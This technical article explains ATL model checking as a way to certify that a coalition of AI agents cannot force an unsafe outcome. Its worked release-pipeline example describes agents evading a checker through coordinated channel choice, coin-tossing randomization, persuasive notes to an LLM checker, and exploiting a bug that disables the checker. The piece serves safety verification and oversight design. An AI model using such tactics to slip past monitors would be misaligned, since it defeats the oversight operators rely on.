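# ATL model checking as a safety certificate for coalitions of AI agents, and how it holds up when the environment model is wrong

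## What would a certificate that AI agents cannot force an unsafe outcome say?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about no matter what everyone else does. A model checker is a program that determines whether such a statement is true in a mathematical model of a system. The agents can be anything that makes choices. In early examples, they were computer processes, or a train and the controller of a railway crossing. They can also be AI agents, which are programs in which a language model picks an action, such as running a command or uploading a file, reads the result, and repeats until the task is over.

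Companies now run such agents in teams, and agents that are harmless one at a time may together cause an outcome that nobody wanted. An engineer can express this worry in ATL as "these agents have a joint plan that leads to an unsafe state, no matter what anyone else does", and give it to a model checker along with a model of the system. If the answer is "false", that answer is the certificate. It covers what the agents are able to do, but not what they want or what they will probably do.

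### Model checking

Model checking dates from 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently arrived at much the same idea. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009), lists the parts of a typical model checker: a language for specifications, a way of encoding the system as a state machine, and a procedure that searches the state machine exhaustively. A state machine is a finite list of situations, or states, with arrows showing which state can follow which. The specification uses temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic: X for "at the next step", F for "at some point", G for "always" and U for "until". "Nothing bad ever happens" becomes G ¬bad, where ¬ means "not". If the specification fails, most model checkers print a run of the system that breaks it, and some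 engineers use the tools for this feature alone. Hardware and software companies apply the method to circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. Unlike testing, the method covers every run of the model, but it covers only the model, which someone has to build first.

### From runs to games

The older temporal logics can express that a property holds on every run of a system, or on at least one. Neither kind of claim suits two AI agents with an overseer. Requiring every run to be safe is too strict, because some run will go wrong if the overseer happens not to be watching, and knowing that some run is safe gives almost no assurance.

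In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002; conference version 1997), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman added a question between the two: can some components of a system guarantee the property whatever the others do? One of their examples is a protocol for processors that share memory. The older computation tree logic (CTL) can express that a given processor will always be able to reach a memory cell if all the processors cooperate. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express that the processor can reach the cell no matter what the others do. The paper calls the first "collaborative possibility" and the second "adversarial possibility". A safety engineer can apply the second notion to harm, asking whether the agents can cause it regardless of what the other components do.

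The models that ATL describes are concurrent game structures. Each has four ingredients:

- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states, each with labels for the facts that are true there, such as "unsafe";
- for every agent in every state, a list of at least one available action;
- a transition function, which takes the current state and one action from each agent and returns exactly one next state.

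In each round, all the agents choose their actions at once, and the structure moves to its next state. Turn-taking is the special case in which only one agent has a real choice in each state.

A strategy for an agent is a function that takes the history so far, meaning the finite sequence of states up to now, and returns an action available in the last state. A coalition C is any set of agents, and a joint strategy for C consists of one strategy per member. Once C has fixed a joint strategy, many runs are still possible, because the agents outside C can still choose any available actions. The outcome set contains every infinite run from the starting state in which the members of C follow their strategies at each step. *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023) describes the outsiders as "picking their actions arbitrarily". C cannot count on them, but they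 need not be hostile. The outcome set includes runs in which an outsider works against C, helps it or acts without any plan.

ATL's key symbol is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. A formula that starts with it is true in a state when C has a joint strategy for which every run in the outcome set has the required property. In the table, p and r stand for labels.

| Formula | What every run in the outcome set must do |
|---|---|
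| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X p | satisfy p at the next state |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F p | satisfy p at some state, now or later |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G p | satisfy p at every state, the present one included |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ p U r | reach a state with r, and satisfy p at every state before it |

A toy example in Goranko's *Logic-based specification and verification of multi-agent systems* (2024) shows why the formula has to specify the coalition. Two robots, Yin and Yang, push a trolley along tracks. They usually push in opposite directions with equal force, but in two of the states the trolley moves to its goal if both push at once. In those states ⟨⟨Yin⟩⟩X goal and ⟨⟨Yang⟩⟩X goal are both false, but ⟨⟨Yin, Yang⟩⟩X goal is true. If the label were "unsafe" instead of "goal", checking each robot separately would not reveal that the two together can force an unsafe outcome.

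### A release pipeline with two agents and a checker

A certificate might cover, for example, a small system in which a company lets two AI agents publish software. In each round, the builder uploads a release to one of two channels, and the deployer opens one of the two to customers. If they pick different channels, nothing happens and they can try again in the next round. If they pick the same channel, a release goes out on it. A third party, the checker, inspects one channel per round, choosing at the same moment as the agents. If the agents release on the inspected channel, the checker catches them and shuts both down permanently. If they release on the other channel, unreviewed software reaches customers and nobody can recall it.

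The model has three states: N (normal operation), U (an unsafe release has happened) and H (the agents have halted). Only U carries the label "unsafe". The coalition C consists of the builder and the deployer, and the checker is the opponent. (The letter U now does double duty, but the "until" operator plays no part in the example.)

| Current state | Builder | Deployer | Checker inspects 1 | Checker inspects 2 |
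|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | channel 1 | channel 1 | H | U |
| N | channel 2 | channel 2 | U | H |
| N | channel 1 | channel 2 | N | N |
| N | channel 2 | channel 1 | N | N |
| U | no choice | no choice | U | U |
| H | no choice | no choice | H | H |

The table counts every uninspected release as a disaster. This is more pessimistic than reality, but the purpose is to find out what the agents could do if they meant harm. The table is also optimistic in one way, because it leaves out any mistakes the checker might make on the channel it inspects.

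### The formula, word by word

For this system the certificate is the formula

¬⟨⟨builder, deployer⟩⟩F unsafe

at state N. It reads aloud as follows.

| Symbol | Reading |
|---|---|
| ¬ | It is not the case that |
| ⟨⟨builder, deployer⟩⟩ | the builder and the deployer have a joint strategy which guarantees, whatever the checker does, that |
| F | now or at some later time |
| unsafe | the system is in an unsafe state. |

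In short, the two agents cannot force an unsafe release. This is an inability certificate, a verdict that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe is false in the model.

The formula is true at N, and the system is small enough to prove this with a short argument. For any joint strategy of the builder and the deployer, the outcome set includes a run on which the checker always inspects the channel that the deployer opens. If the two agents never pick the same channel, this run stays in N forever. If they do at some point, it goes to H and stays there. Either way it never visits U, so no joint strategy guarantees U. For systems with millions of states, a model checker replaces this kind of reasoning with a mechanical search.

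A CTL model checker would correctly report that the unsafe state U is reachable from N, since one possible run has a release on channel 1 while the checker looks at channel 2. But that result doesn't account for the checker's ability to prevent the unsafe outcome.

The verdict also holds for any smaller coalition within the one named in the formula, but not necessarily for a larger one. If the builder alone could force an unsafe release, the builder and the deployer together could too, so ruling it out for the pair rules it out for each of them. But if the checker joins C, the coalition can force an unsafe release in one round, with both agents on channel 1 and the checker inspecting channel 2. Choosing whom to leave out of the coalition is therefore a safety judgement, which the model checker does not assess. If the checker is itself a language model that might cooperate with the agents,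 a certificate for the pair is not enough.

Formulas of this kind date back to the introduction of ATL. Alur and colleagues model a railway crossing where a train can request entry, the controller can grant or refuse the request, and a train that has been granted entry can then choose to enter or give up its permission. One property they specify is that whenever the train is outside the gate, the controller cannot force it to enter. An inability certificate for AI agents has the same form, with the agents in place of the controller and the unsafe state in place of the gate.

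### Why retraining leaves the verdict alone

Nothing in the formula refers to what the agents have learned. It has no term for their weights, their training data or their goals. The quantifier ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ ranges over all functions from histories to actions, including functions that no neural network has ever computed, and the certificate denies that any of them works. When the company replaces the builder with a newer model, the new builder follows some other strategy, and the proof had already dealt with that one. (Strategies in this definition do not toss coins. Randomising agents still cannot make the unsafe release certain, but they can make it likely.)

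This is unusual among ways of verifying learned systems. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods that check one trained network at a time. A typical question is whether a robot's network ever outputs "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, for any sensor reading within a given margin of noise. More ambitious methods analyze the network and its environment together over many steps. In each case the network is an input to the verification problem, so the result does not cover the network after another round of training.

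Verification that depends on a particular policy can, however, certify an agent that has the power to do harm and does not use it, which an inability certificate cannot do. A coding agent with unrestricted permission to delete the production database cannot get an inability certificate however well it behaves, because deleting the database is one of its possible strategies. The certificate depends on what agents can do, regardless of their character. This may be acceptable to a developer who doubts that anyone can verify good character in a large language model, but it rules out many useful deployments.

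*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) comes close to the same idea from control engineering, and uses actual language models. A filter between the agent and its tools permits certain actions in each state, always including HALT, which ends the task safely. Unsafe states are permanent, as U is in the release pipeline. Baheri and Wei bound the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps under the worst controller the filter allows. In each state, that controller picks the permitted action with the highest chance of eventual harm. The bound also holds for controllers that use the whole transcript, change their behaviour over time or act at random.

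"The certificate belongs to the interface, not the model," they write, so replacing the model does not require recomputing the certificate. In their experiments, seven controllers, six of them built on language models with downloadable weights, produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. That is consistent with the theorem, but the claim about every controller rests on the proof, because testing seven controllers could not establish it, however many episodes were run. Their setting is simpler than ATL's because it has a single controller in a probabilistic environment instead of a coalition facing opponents, but it is also richer because it yields a probability rather than a yes or no.

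Baheri and Wei also state the assumptions behind their guarantee, most of which also apply to ATL. An action's result may depend on the state, but not on which controller chose the action. A file system meets this condition because it deletes a file the same way whoever asks, while an environment that adapts to the agent's identity does not. The engineer must also know every result that each tool call can have. Listing extra results only loosens the bound, but omitting a possible one breaks the guarantee.

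For the release pipeline, the corresponding condition is that the table is right about the states, actions and transitions. Retraining alone changes none of these, but a product update released with the new model might, for instance by giving the builder a tool for writing to a third channel. A new model can also expose an existing error in the table. Suppose the checker has always had a bug that lets anyone with upload rights switch it off, and the new builder notices it although the old one never did. Retraining has not made the certificate false, because the action was always available and the table was wrong from the start. But a more capable agent is better at finding what the modeller left out, so in practice a new model is still a good reason to check the table again.

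### An idea with little practice behind it

Tools for checking ATL exist and have been used on somewhat similar problems. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, built a model checker for a more expressive relative of ATL and tried it on a cybersecurity scenario with an attacker and several defenders. The approach has hardly been used to verify language-model agents. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in such agents. Only two of the 38 verified systems with several agents, and neither used ATL. One merged a group of robots into a single state machine and checked that. The other treated the language model as a source of arbitrary choices inside one state machine and applied CTL. Both methods can show which states the combined system may reach, but not whether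 some of the agents could force an outcome against the others, which is what an inability certificate is about. For now, the case for the certificate rests on theory and on related work such as the filter for tool calls, because there is no record of deployments.

The value of an inability certificate depends on what the verdict tells the company if the model is exact, and on how much of the verdict still holds if it is not. Even if the pipeline model is exact, the proof relied on a run in which the checker happened to inspect the right channel every time, and it is far from obvious that a real checker could arrange this. The model is also inexact, because a real checker will occasionally miss a bad release on the channel it is inspecting, so the entry H in the table should read "H, nearly always".

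## How does the algorithm decide whether a coalition can force an outcome?

ATL model checkers work backwards from the unsafe states, because no program can try every strategy. A strategy may depend on the whole history of a run, so a coalition can have infinitely many strategies even in a three-state model. The checker starts with the set of unsafe states and, in each round, adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set. It stops when a round adds nothing. If the starting state is not in the final set, the coalition cannot force an unsafe state.

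### One step back

Every round uses the same operation. For a coalition C and a set of states Q, Pre_C(Q) is the set of states in which C has a joint action (one available action per member) that leads into Q whatever the agents outside C choose. In symbols, with δ for the transition function:

Pre_C(Q) = { s : C has a joint action a at s such that δ(s, a, b) ∈ Q for every joint action b of the others }

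C needs a single choice that works against everything the others might do. A good answer to each of their choices is not enough, because all the agents choose at the same time. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) notes that control theorists call this operation "controllable predecessors".

In the release pipeline, C is the builder and the deployer, and they have four joint actions at N.

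| Builder, deployer | Possible next states | All inside {U}? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | H, U | no |
| 2, 2 | H, U | no |
| 1, 2 | N | no |
| 2, 1 | N | no |

So N is not in Pre_C({U}). The system never leaves H or U, so H is not in Pre_C({U}) and U is. Therefore Pre_C({U}) = {U}.

### Searching for a way to force U

The procedure for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe repeats this step until the set stops growing:

```
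CanReach(C, Unsafe):
    W := Unsafe
    repeat
        New := Pre_C(W) minus W
        W := W ∪ New
    until New is empty
    return W
```

The formula is true in exactly the states that the procedure returns. For the pipeline, W starts as {U} and the first round adds no states, so the procedure stops with N outside W, and this result is the inability certificate.

A small change to the pipeline makes the search longer. Suppose the company adds a maintenance mode M in which the checker does not run, and lets the builder switch from N to M whatever the other two do. In M the agents pick channels as before. Matching channels lead to U, and different channels leave the system in M. The first round of the search adds M, since both agents can pick channel 1 and nobody can stop them. The second round adds N, since the builder can force M. The third adds nothing, but N is already in W, so the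 certificate no longer holds. The order in which the states entered W also shows the engineer the agents' plan, which is to switch to maintenance and then release on channel 1.

### Why the answer is right

We can number each state in W by the round in which it entered, with 0 for the unsafe states. A state numbered 5 entered because C has a joint action there that leads to a lower-numbered state, whatever the others do. If C plays such an action every time, the number falls at each step, and the run reaches an unsafe state within five steps. So C can force the outcome from every state in W.

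Once the loop has stopped, each joint action of C in a state outside W has at least one reply by the others that keeps the next state outside W, because otherwise another round would have added the state. Any joint strategy for C, however complicated, prescribes a joint action at every step, so from a state outside W, some reply at each step keeps the run outside W. The resulting run follows the strategy but never becomes unsafe, so the strategy fails.

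The loop always ends, since each round except the last adds at least one of finitely many states.

The proof also shows that C needs no memory, because the winning action depends only on the current state. Alur and colleagues note that such memory-free strategies are enough for ATL in general. An AI agent with a long transcript or a file of notes therefore has no more power to force an unsafe state in the model than one that forgets everything after each step. This holds only if all the agents can see the whole current state. If they see only part of it, memory can help, and the model-checking problem can become undecidable.

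### Keeping a property forever

For ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G good, the procedure instead starts with all the good states and removes those from which C cannot guarantee staying in the set.

```
CanKeep(C, Good):
    W := Good
    repeat
        Lost := W minus Pre_C(W)
        W := W minus Lost
    until Lost is empty
    return W
```

From each state that survives, C has a joint action that keeps the run in W, so it can keep the run there forever by choosing such an action at every step. When a state is removed, it is because the other agents have a reply to every joint action of C that leads outside the set as it stood at that step, and a series of such replies eventually takes the run out of the good states.

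The railway crossing example of Alur and colleagues illustrates the procedure. Its four states are "outside", "requested", "granted" and "in the gate". The procedure looks for the states from which the controller can keep the train out forever, starting with the three in which the train is not in the gate. The first round removes "granted", because a train with permission may enter. The second round removes nothing, because from "outside" the train can only wait or make a request, and from "requested" the controller can refuse. So the controller can keep the train out as long as it has not granted permission.

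Alur and colleagues use this result inside a larger formula, which requires that on every run, whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller can keep it out. A model checker evaluates nested formulas like this one from the inside out. It finds the states where the inner formula is true, gives them a new label, and then treats the label like any other fact. To handle "until", it uses the first procedure but adds a state only if the condition before "until" is true there.

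### The cost, and what the usual figure leaves out

The loop above recomputes Pre_C in every round. A faster version keeps a counter, for each joint action of C at each state, of how many of the others' replies still lead outside W. When a state enters W, the program lowers the counters of the joint actions that can lead to it. A joint action wins when its counter reaches zero. The program therefore processes each transition only once. Alur and colleagues give a bound of O(m·ℓ), where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. An inability certificate is a very short formula, so checking it takes about as long as reading the transition table once.

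That sounds cheap, but the table can be enormous. It needs an entry for each combination of actions in each state, so ten agents with five actions each need almost ten million entries per state. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that the polynomial bound therefore holds only for models that list every transition. Engineers usually write something shorter. For the pipeline at N, three rules do the job:

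```
if builder and deployer pick different channels: go to N
else if the checker inspects that channel:       go to H
else:                                            go to U
```

With a hundred channels, the table for N would have a million entries, while the rules would need only a few hundred basic conditions. But to decide from the rules whether N belongs to Pre_C(Q), the program must determine whether some setting of the agents' choices makes a logical formula true for every setting of the checker's choices. Laroussinie and colleagues prove that ATL model checking on models in this style is Δ₃ᴾ-complete. This means that it would take polynomial time if the program could answer each "is there a choice that works against every reply" question in a single step. Without that ability, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

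Model checking takes even more computation when the model is written in a full modelling language. The engineer writes small programs with variables, and thirty yes-or-no variables can describe a billion states. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, 2013) cites an earlier result by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge that ATL model checking takes exponential time for one such language, reactive modules.

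These are worst cases, and some real systems have structure that makes checking easier. Pedersen and colleagues study groups of interchangeable agents, such as sensors that raise an alarm if enough of them detect something. If only the number of agents that pick each action matters, the model doesn't need to record which agent did what. For fifty agents with four actions each, that cuts the number of combinations from about 10³⁰ to 23,426. A company that runs fifty copies of one coding agent with identical permissions might benefit if the environment responds the same way to every copy.

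Repeated components are another kind of structure. *Hierarchical Models of Multi-Agent Systems* (Galimullin, Jamroga and colleagues, KR 2026) lets a model contain other models as boxes with entrances and exits. Its example is a voting procedure that uses one registration module twice, for online and on-site registration. Unfolding the boxes into an ordinary model can make it exponentially larger. In one family of models in the paper, each module contains one copy of every module below it, so thirty modules would unfold into more than half a billion copies.

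Their algorithm avoids the unfolding. For a formula like ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe, it sorts the entrances of each module into "yes" (C can force the outcome inside the module), "maybe" (C can force an exit, so the answer depends on what comes after) and "no". It also copies the module for the different combinations of exits from which C can go on to succeed. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so the running time may still be exponential in bad cases, but it is linear in the size of the hierarchical model for short formulas and modules with few exits. An approval step with only two exits, "granted" and "refused", would suit the algorithm. Galimullin and colleagues have not yet implemented it, so nobody knows how it performs on a real system.

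### When plain ATL is not enough

ATL allows one temporal operator after each ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. Its extension ATL* allows any combination. For example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(FG ¬request ∨ GF grant) means that agent a can ensure that either requests eventually stop or grants keep occurring forever. Alur and colleagues proved that model checking for ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. For formulas of bounded length, the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

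Plain safety does not need this extra power, because "C can force an unsafe state" takes a single F. The rule "no release without an earlier approval" concerns the order of events, but an engineer can still handle it by adding one bit to the state, which records whether approval has been given, and labelling a state unsafe if a release happens while the bit is off. This at most doubles the number of states. The ATL*AS tool does something similar automatically, by translating the formula into a small state machine that runs alongside the model.

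Fairness assumptions, which rule out runs where an agent ignores some option forever, are harder to avoid. In the railway model, the train cannot force its way into the gate because the controller may refuse every request. Formally this is an inability certificate, but it is a poor one if no real controller refuses forever. Alur and colleagues add the assumption that a controller who keeps getting requests will grant some of them, and the train can then force its way in by continuing to ask. A person who approves the requests of AI agents is in a similar position to the controller. If the model allows that person to say no forever, the certificate may depend on more patience than any human has. Model checking under these assumptions is PSPACE-complete, though it stays polynomial if their number has a fixed limit.

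### What current tools can handle

The published measurements come from desktop computers and mostly from artificial benchmarks, so they are only a rough guide. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli released ATL*AS as a preprint in October 2025 and presented it at the AAMAS conference in 2026. They tested it on a machine with 16 GB of memory. In one benchmark, several agents control a counter, and the formula has the form ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe, with "the counter is at its maximum" in place of "unsafe".

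ATL*AS can store states explicitly, by listing them one by one, or symbolically, by describing whole sets of states with compressed logical formulas called binary decision diagrams. In the symbolic version, a short expression like "the counter is below 40" can cover thousands of states. MCMAS-SL[1G], in the table, is an older tool for a more general logic. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli used it for comparison because no other tool handled ATL* directly.

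| Tool | Benchmark | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL*AS, explicit | counter | nearly 500,000 | over 27 hours |
| ATL*AS, symbolic | counter | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |
| ATL*AS, symbolic | attack on five servers | over 1 million | under 1 hour |
| ATL*AS, symbolic, infinite runs | scheduler for 6 processes | 257 | 21.4 seconds |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | scheduler for 6 processes | 257 | 60,851 seconds (about 17 hours) |

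The first three rows are for runs that end after a fixed number of steps. Checking infinite runs was often slower by several orders of magnitude. The scheduler benchmark needs ATL*, because its formula requires that a waiting process always stops waiting eventually. Long formulas are also a problem. On a model with only about 1,000 states, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli checked increasingly long formulas, each listing counter values to reach in order. The time began to grow exponentially at 12 values, and at 19 every program they used to translate the formula ran out of resources.

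The server scenario is the closest of these benchmarks to a safety certificate. Its two defenders share a budget, and Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli searched for the smallest budget that lets them guarantee that a given server ends up free of the attacker within ten steps. The minimum was between 10 and 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders use to judge how suspicious a server looks. A company could use a model checker the same way to find out how much oversight it has to pay for.

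Twenty-two yes-or-no facts are enough to generate four million states. A model with three million states can represent permissions, approvals and a few stages of a release, but not the contents of a code repository, so the engineer has to decide what to leave out.

Hausmann, Humml and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up the computation of Pre_C in *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames*. For each state and each coalition, their program first lists the sets of next states to which the coalition can confine the system. The builder and the deployer have four joint actions at N, but their list has only two entries, {H, U} and {N}, because some of those actions have the same effect. To decide whether a state is in Pre_C(Q), the program then checks whether any set on the list for that state and coalition is contained in Q.

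How much this helps depends on how many joint actions are equivalent. In one test game with ten states and four agents, each agent picks a number and only the sum matters. As the agents got more numbers to choose from, the checking time stayed almost constant, and the program became faster than MCMAS, the standard ATL model checker. These times exclude preparing the lists, which took steeply longer as the choices increased. In a game of knights attacking each other's castles, where almost every combination of moves has a different result, MCMAS was faster throughout. On random models with ten states and four agents, the preparation saved time overall only once formulas reached a size of about 16, and one version of the program needed much longer formulas. A single inability certificate is shorter than that. But the lists cover every coalition, so preparing them might be worthwhile if an engineer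 wants to know which groups of agents are dangerous.

None of these tools handles probabilities, which need separate software such as PRISM-games.

### Letting a language model look for the strategy

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, June 2026) uses a language model to propose strategies and a model checker to test them. It works with NatATL, a variant of ATL that allows only strategies a person could write as a short list of rules. In the pipeline with a maintenance mode, the builder's list might be "in normal operation, switch to maintenance; otherwise, pick channel 1". The formula sets a limit k on the total length of the coalition's rules. This restriction makes the problem harder, because the backward search may find a winning strategy that no short list can express. Existing tools therefore try the possible lists one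 by one, and the number of lists grows exponentially with k.

Aruta and colleagues gave the task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. It receives the game, the coalition, the limit and the goal, and returns a list of rules for each member. The model checker VITAMIN accepts the proposal only if it respects the limit and guarantees the goal whatever the other agents do. If the proposal fails although ordinary ATL model checking shows that some winning strategy exists, the language model receives an explanation and tries again.

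The outcome was right in 92% of 1,411 test cases. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that did not work, and VITAMIN rejected it. In the remaining 72, the language model found no strategy, although ATL model checking had not ruled one out. Some of those 72 may not be real misses, because ATL model checking ignores the limit on strategy length. The approach also scaled better than exhaustive search. NatSTV, an existing tool, took about 312 seconds on a model with 12 states and a coalition of three, and timed out at 14 states. The new method needed about 200 seconds for 50 states, a coalition of 11 and a length limit of 100. On a model with six states, however, the new method took around 70 seconds, while NatSTV took less than one.

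A safety certificate, however, must show that no strategy lets the coalition force an unsafe state. A single working strategy proves the opposite, that ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe is true, even if it came from an unreliable source, because the model checker tests it against every possible reply. If a language model proposes a thousand strategies and all of them fail, the next one might still succeed. A stronger language model would miss fewer strategies, but its failure to find one would still not be a proof. When Aruta and colleagues' system correctly reports that there is no strategy, that answer comes from ordinary ATL model checking. It carries over to NatATL because a coalition with no winning strategy at all has no short one. The reverse does not hold, so even a proof that no short strategy exists would be of little use for certifying AI agents, which can follow long and complicated plans.

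Guessing is better suited to challenging a certificate than to issuing one. There is little reason to guess when the model has an explicit transition table, because the backward search decides ordinary ATL formulas in linear time. Guessing could be useful when the table is too large to write out.

A language model could also guess the evidence for a negative answer, though Aruta and colleagues do not try this. The correctness proof shows that this evidence is a set of states that includes the starting state and no unsafe ones, and in which every joint action of C has some reply that keeps the run inside the set. A model checker can confirm such a guess with a single use of Pre_C, without repeating the search. For the original pipeline, the set is {N, H}.

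## Does "cannot force" mean that the unsafe outcome will not happen?

No, the unsafe outcome can still happen when the inability certificate is true. The builder and the deployer in the release pipeline cannot force an unsafe release, but if they choose their channel by tossing a coin, they succeed half the time, however the checker chooses which channel to inspect. If the company relaxes one rule, so that the checker blocks a bad release but lets the agents continue, the certificate is still true, but the agents eventually succeed with probability 1.

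### A checker that never guesses wrong

The proof of the pipeline's certificate uses only one safe run for each joint strategy, the run on which the checker inspects the deployer's channel every time, and it holds even if that run is unlikely.

Alur and colleagues define the truth of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ formulas through a game. In each round, a protagonist picks actions for the members of C, and then an antagonist picks actions for everybody else. In the pipeline, the antagonist chooses where the checker looks after learning which channel the agents picked. "The agents cannot force an unsafe release" therefore means that they cannot force one against a checker with this information.

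The antagonist also never misses an inspection that would stop the agents. Suppose the checker has a third option, to inspect neither channel, so that any release in that round goes out unreviewed. If the checker always takes this option, the agents can reach U in the first round. The certificate is still true, because the checker could still choose either of the two useful options. Giving the opponents extra actions can never falsify an inability certificate, since it only adds to the replies that a strategy of C has to beat.

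Persuasion raises the same problem. If the checker is a language model, the builder might attach a note to a release claiming that channel 1 needs no review today. An engineer can add the note to the builder's actions, but in ATL the checker is free to ignore it, and the antagonist does so whenever that helps to stop C. The cautious fix is to move the checker into C. This amounts to assuming that the checker always gives in, and the certificate no longer holds. A milder assumption, such as the checker giving in 5% of the time, needs a model with probabilities.

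### Prevention is a stronger claim

The company probably wants to know whether the checker can stop the agents. A prevention certificate is the verdict that the agents outside C have a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever C does. It is written ⟨⟨others⟩⟩G safe, where "safe" labels every state that is not unsafe. For the pipeline, the formula is ⟨⟨checker⟩⟩G safe.

This formula is false at N. Any strategy for the checker fixes its channel for the first round, so the strategy's outcome set includes a run in which both agents pick the other channel and the system goes directly to U. The checker therefore cannot prevent an unsafe release, even though the agents cannot force one.

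The two claims are consistent because they put "for every" and "there is" in a different order. Inability means for every joint strategy of C there is some behaviour of the checker that defeats it, possibly a different one each time, whereas prevention means there is a single checker strategy that defeats every joint strategy of C.

Alur and colleagues give an example with two players who have two moves each, where a label p is true in the next state exactly when the moves match. The first player cannot ensure p, and the second cannot avoid it. In their introduction, they treat "component a cannot violate the property" as shorthand for "the other components can keep it true", but their example a few pages later shows that the two are not equivalent.

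When agents choose at the same time, there can be outcomes that C cannot force but the others cannot avoid. Alur and colleagues point out that this cannot happen in turn-based models, where C can force an outcome exactly when the others cannot avoid it. In the pipeline, whether C can force the unsafe outcome therefore depends on who commits first.

| Order of choices in each round | Can the agents force an unsafe release? | Can the checker prevent one? |
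|---|---|---|
| The agents commit, then the checker chooses | no | yes |
| All choose at once | no | no |
| The checker commits, then the agents choose | yes | no |

ATL evaluates each question about the simultaneous game as if the side trying to guarantee something had to reveal its choice first. The inability certificate therefore gives the same result for the first two rows, although the company is much safer in the first. The table also suggests a repair, which is to hold every release in a queue until the checker has seen which channel it is on. The checker can then always inspect the right one.

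### Three certificates in order of strength

A still stronger claim uses the empty coalition. The outcome set of ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ contains every run of the model, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G safe means that no run leads to harm, whatever the agents do. This is the ordinary "on all runs" claim of CTL.

| Formula | Meaning | What the real overseer has to do | Pipeline as given | Pipeline with a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G safe | no behaviour at all leads to harm | nothing | false | false |
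| ⟨⟨others⟩⟩G safe | the others can keep the system safe whatever C does | follow a known strategy | false | true |
| ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩F unsafe | C has no strategy that guarantees harm | happen to reply well | true | true |

Each formula implies the ones below it. If no run is unsafe, any strategy of the other agents keeps the system safe. If the other agents have a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever C does, they can use it against any joint strategy of C, so C cannot force an unsafe outcome.

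A prevention certificate still shows only that the checker can keep the system safe, and the checker may not follow the strategy that does so. But the backward search for ⟨⟨checker⟩⟩G safe also produces that strategy, which needs no memory and can be as short as "inspect the channel of the release in the queue". The company can turn the strategy into a fixed program. When the engineer then deletes the checker's other options from the model, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G safe also becomes true. The company cannot get such a program from an inability certificate, because the checker's winning reply depends on a choice that the checker cannot see.

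### Agents that toss a coin

ATL strategies are deterministic, but real agents can randomize their actions. Language models usually sample their output at random, and an agent with a command line can call a random-number generator.

In the pipeline as given, suppose the two agents toss a coin in the first round and both pick channel 1 on heads and channel 2 on tails. Whichever channel the checker inspects, the agents pick the other one with probability 1/2. The checker can limit their chance of success to 1/2 by tossing a coin in every round to choose which channel to inspect. A release in any round then has a 1/2 chance of being inspected, and the agents are out of the game after one caught release.

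The agents do not need a common coin here. If each tosses its own, they pick different channels half the time, but they can try again after a mismatch, so their chance of ending in U rather than H is still 1/2.

Now let the checker merely block a bad release, so that the system returns to N instead of going to H. Write v for the probability that the agents eventually reach U from N. With a coin toss they succeed at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise they are back where they started:

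v = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · v = (1 + v)/2

The only solution is v = 1. The agents succeed within k rounds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 75% after two rounds and 99.9% after ten.

The ATL verdict for this version is still "cannot force". Whether both agents pick channel 1 or both pick channel 2, the next state may be N, so the backward search never adds N to the set {U}. The certificate holds only because there is a run on which the checker guesses right in every round forever. If the agents choose their channel by tossing a coin, that run has probability zero.

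*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1998; journal version 2007) describes a snowball fight with the same structure. In each round, one player throws a snowball at the left or right window, and the other stands behind one of them. For every deterministic strategy of the thrower, the other player has a strategy that dodges every throw, so the thrower cannot force a hit. But a thrower who picks the window by tossing a coin each round eventually hits with probability 1. The paper calls the thrower's inability to force a hit "rather counterintuitive" and explains that a deterministic strategy depends only on the history, which both players see, so some strategy of the opponent anticipates every throw. A coin toss creates information during the game that no strategy of the opponent can anticipate.

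*Qualitative Analysis of Concurrent Mean-payoff Games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2014) covers the same game under its classic name, matching pennies, and reaches the same result. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) state the general point in *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*: "Deterministic strategies are useless in concurrent games, regardless of memory."

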